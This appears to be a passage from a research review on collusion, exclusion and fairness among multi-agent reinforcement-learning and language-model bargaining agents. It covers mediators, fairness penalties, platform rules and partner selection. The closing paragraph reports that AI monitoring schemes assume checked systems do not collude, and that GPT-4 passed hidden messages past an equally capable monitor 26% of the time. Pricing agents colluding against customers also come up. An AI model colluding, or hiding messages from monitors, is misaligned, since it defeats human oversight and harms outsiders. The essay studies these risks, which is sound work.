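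A joint score can miss exclusion completely. Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion partly by how far a group's score fell, but two agents that take a third agent's share leave the total unchanged. An evaluation of bargaining agents should therefore report several things:

- the total gain as a fraction of the best possible total, and how often the agents failed to agree;
- each agent's average and lowest realised shares, with results separated by role;
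- how often each agent missed out although it could have added value;
- what each agent could have expected by refusing, which is necessary for detecting exploitation;
- gains and losses for people who had no part in the negotiation, such as customers.

The number of games matters too. If nobody misses out in 100 independent games, the true rate of exclusion could still be about 3%. A standing pact is easier to detect. In the majority game, an agent facing a pact misses out in about 20 of 30 games instead of 10, which is too large a difference to be chance. However, 30 games with one set of trained agents provide little evidence about the next set. When Piche and colleagues trained agents with Advantage Alignment, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, so an evaluation also needs several training runs and games between agents from different runs.

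### Letting a mediator choose the leader

According to Hammond and colleagues, remedies that rely on every agent using the same learning algorithm, or on changing the agents' goals, are unlikely to help when self-interested companies develop their agents independently.

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi leave the agents selfish and change who gets to lead. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, one agent leads in each round, and the other follows its choice. A leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower −2. If one agent leads for four rounds and always defects, its follower ends with −8. If the two agents take turns leading over those rounds, each ends with 2 if they defect when leading, or 6 if they cooperate. Taking turns therefore prevents the worst outcome, but leaders still need a reason to cooperate.

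The mediator provides that reason. It is a separate learning program that chooses the leader in each round, and it works in three ways:

1. It chooses leaders so as to raise the lowest expected return in the group.
2. It keeps a record of what each agent has earned, so an agent that leads fairly has a better chance of leading again.
3. At the end of the game, it can take reward from one agent and give it to another. This discourages leaders from defecting in the last round, when they have no future turns to lose.

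In tests with two and four agents, the mediator reached the best possible minimum return in a version of Chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders or a vote among the agents. Without the final transfers, leaders acted fairly in every round except the last.

Agents with different owners could use such a mediator, since each agent pursues only its own reward. But their owners would have to agree on a measure of fairness, reveal their agents' rewards and let the mediator move money between them. An owner could also understate its agent's earnings to get more turns as leader.

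The games also leave out much of what makes bargaining difficult, because followers couldn't refuse and leaders couldn't exclude anyone. In the majority game, a mediator would have to keep its choice of the next proposer secret, because a proposer can take everything when everyone knows who will propose next. If the mediator always chose the agent that had earned the least so far, its choice would be easy to predict.

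### Adding fairness to the training objective

Developers can also train agents to value fairness directly. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, modified a standard learning method known as PPO. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

penalty = α × gap in past rewards + β × gap in predicted future rewards.

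Each gap is the difference between the average rewards of two groups, and α and β set how much each gap counts. In one test, set in a simulated hospital, one agent sent patients to wards, another assigned escorts, and a third moved doctors between wards. The penalty compared patients with impaired mobility to other patients, so it protected people affected by the agents' decisions rather than the agents themselves.

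| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between the groups' rewards | Gap per 100 patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 69 | 5.31 | 7.7 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 106 | 6.62 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary PPO | 106 | 6.83 | 6.4 |
| SOTO, an earlier fairness method | 240 | 9.10 | 3.8 |

The first setting reduced the gap by 22% compared with ordinary PPO, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients. With the second, the hospital treated as many patients as with ordinary PPO, but the gap fell by only 3%. A third setting, with both weights at 0.25, widened the gap slightly, to 6.98.

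La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Fair-PPO found the fairest solutions in the hospital, but a gap can also shrink because the total reward is smaller. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing the gap by the number of patients treated, and SOTO then looks fairest. This correction assumes that rewards rise roughly in proportion to the number of patients treated. Even without it, many patients would probably prefer a hospital that treats 240 people a day to one that treats 69.

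The trade-off was milder for robots that had to spread out over several destinations. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the robots to travel similar distances. During training, they assigned destinations so that the longest journey was as short as possible, and they added a reward based on

fairness = average distance ÷ standard deviation of the distances.

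These agents scored about 21% higher on fairness than agents trained to minimise total distance, but travelled about 7% further in total, averaged over tests with three to ten agents. In one example with three agents, fairness rose from 3.45 to 6.14, so the standard deviation fell from 29% to 16% of the average distance. The total distance rose from 9.36 to 9.82.

The highest fairness score in that example, 6.50, went to three agents trained with random destinations, one of which never reached a destination. The measure counts distance travelled, not success, so a group can score well even when one member travels far without arriving.

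Both methods suit a hospital or a fleet of robots with a single owner, but they are much less suitable for rivals. A delivery company has no reason to send its drone on a longer route to spare a competitor's drone, and each company would gain by removing the fairness term from its own agent while the others kept theirs. An agent that keeps the term could also become easy to exploit, like the language models that Piche and colleagues trained to maximise a pair's total reward. Advantage Alignment resists exploitation better, but it needs the partner's rewards during training, which a rival may not want to share.

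### Changing the rules of bargaining

A platform can change its rules without knowing anything about an agent's goals or training. For example, it could require all agents to agree. In the majority game, this changes the split from 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so no agent is left with nothing.

Unanimity is less suitable when agents contribute very different amounts. In the freight example, each carrier would expect a third of the gain, or 0.29, although carrier 3 adds only 0.12 to what the other two can earn together. Carriers 1 and 2 could get 0.38 each by leaving the platform and working as a pair. Unanimity would therefore protect carrier 3 only if the others had no good alternative to the platform. It also makes deadlock more likely, as in Ali's experiment.

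Rotating the first proposer is a more modest change. Three agents who play the majority game repeatedly could take turns making the first offer, with the next proposer still chosen at random after a refusal. If they treat each game separately, the usual split of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 remains, so one agent still gets nothing in each game. But every agent gets at least 0.7 in total over any three consecutive games. If the first proposer were chosen at random instead, an agent would have a one in 27 chance of getting nothing in all three.

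If the rotation of proposers also applied after refusals within a game, everyone would know who would propose next, and the first proposer could take the whole prize. Over three games, each agent would still get a total of 1, but two agents would get nothing in each game.

Both rules can work for agents with different owners because the platform enforces them and anyone can check that it does. But the platform would have to verify who owns each agent, since an owner could otherwise enter several agents to get more turns or vetoes. Neither rule protects outsiders such as buyers, because sellers that must all agree on a price can still agree on a high one.

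### When exclusion supports cooperation

Preventing all exclusion would remove a useful sanction. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained groups of selfish Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 4 and its partner got nothing. In every round, each agent chose a partner after seeing only what the others had done in their last game, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse.

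When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never recovered. When agents could choose, their behaviour changed in stages over 14 runs of the experiment:

1. At first, almost all agents defected.
2. From about 2,500 episodes, they became better at finding cooperative partners, mainly in order to exploit them.
3. From about 5,000, more agents learned tit-for-tat, copying what a partner had done in its last game, whoever that game was with.
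4. After about 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

The payoffs help explain the change. An agent gains 1 extra point by defecting against a cooperator. On average, others choose each agent once per round, and two cooperators each earn 3 points per game. Once most agents cooperate and avoid defectors, an agent that defects can expect to lose more from missed games than it gains by defecting.

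The sanction also harmed agents that helped enforce it. An agent that punished a defector had "defect" as its last action, so others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most. Inequality between agents peaked in the third stage. A record that also showed what the partner had done would let agents distinguish punishment from an unprovoked defection.

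These agents could never be completely excluded, because a defector could still choose a partner, and that partner could not refuse. The same was true in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), where agents chose partners by reputation for ten rounds at a time. A bargaining agent may be completely excluded if no other agent invites it.

### Telling a sanction from the removal of a weak partner

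Anastassacos and colleagues trained agents that all faced the same payoffs, so none was a weak contributor. Their results support shunning agents that behave badly, but not dropping an agent because it adds little, as carrier 3 does, or because its vote is not needed.

An experiment could separate these by varying an agent's record and its contribution independently. The invented figures below show how often two groups might invite an agent.

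| Agent's record and contribution | Group that shuns defectors | Group that drops weak partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, adds much | 60% | 60% |
| Cooperated, adds little | 55% | 10% |
| Defected, adds much | 10% | 55% |
| Defected, adds little | 5% | 5% |

The middle rows show what each group responds to, which researchers would miss if they compared only the first and last rows, where the groups are almost the same.

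Another way to tell whether exclusion works as an incentive is to check whether the excluded agent can return. An agent excluded for defecting can improve its record by cooperating, but a carrier excluded because of its depot's location can't easily move the depot. If exclusion continues after the agent has changed its behaviour, it no longer works as an incentive. Whether the others profit immediately from exclusion is a less reliable sign, because they profit both from avoiding a likely defector and from leaving out a partner that costs more than it adds.

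Bargaining makes it harder to distinguish punishing defection from punishing resistance to exploitation, because agents may disagree about what counts as defection. An agent that refuses a low offer delays everyone and could look uncooperative, even though its refusal may keep offers fair. If its partners shunned it for refusing, they would be punishing resistance to exploitation. To detect this, researchers could compare how often others invite an agent after it has broken an agreement with how often they invite it after it has only refused a poor offer.

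Shunning can also enforce a cartel. Sellers who stop working with a firm that cuts its prices are punishing it for breaking their norm, as the tit-for-tat agents punished norm-breakers, but the price cuts benefit customers. An evaluation therefore has to consider who gains from the norm as well as whether agents follow it.

### Does better cooperation make collusion easier?

The skills that help agents reach useful agreements also help them collude. Dafoe and colleagues accept this, but they hypothesize, for three reasons, that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm.

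They argue first that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is secondary and will often be smaller. That isn't true in every setting. In Gifting, two agents that could sign contracts gained exactly what the third lost. In the pricing experiment, monopoly prices would cost customers more than the sellers would gain. The argument is stronger for freight, where pooling deliveries creates new savings.

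Their second argument is that improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone gets them, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. This depends on everyone improving by similar amounts. In Anthropic's market, people with the stronger model got better prices than those with the weaker one, and customers facing two pricing algorithms may have no agent of their own.

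The third argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than smaller, parasitic ones. But Dafoe and colleagues observe that competition between groups probably drove this growth. Some of the gains may therefore have come at the expense of the groups that lost, and the survivors' success is weak evidence of how outsiders fared.

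They also suggest that researchers concentrate on skills that favour cooperation over coercion. Non-binding messages might be one example, because an agent can ignore a message that doesn't help it. This protects the recipient, but not a third agent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, such messages made exclusion more common, and the excluded agent could not prevent this by ignoring them. Agreements that bind several parties might be another example, since each party must consent, but agents outside the agreement have no say in it.

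A more direct response is to restrict agents where cooperation would do harm. A marketplace could require pricing algorithms that can't learn to collude. But Nisan and Zerah's learners of this kind also almost never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so the restriction makes sense for competing sellers but not for freight carriers that want to share routes.

The same choice arises when developers use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposed safety methods depend on the two systems not cooperating, and that few researchers have tested this assumption. Some argue that developers can prevent collusion by limiting the systems' communication or giving them different goals and training data. Requiring messages in ordinary language may not be enough. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected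 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5, even though the monitoring model was equally capable.
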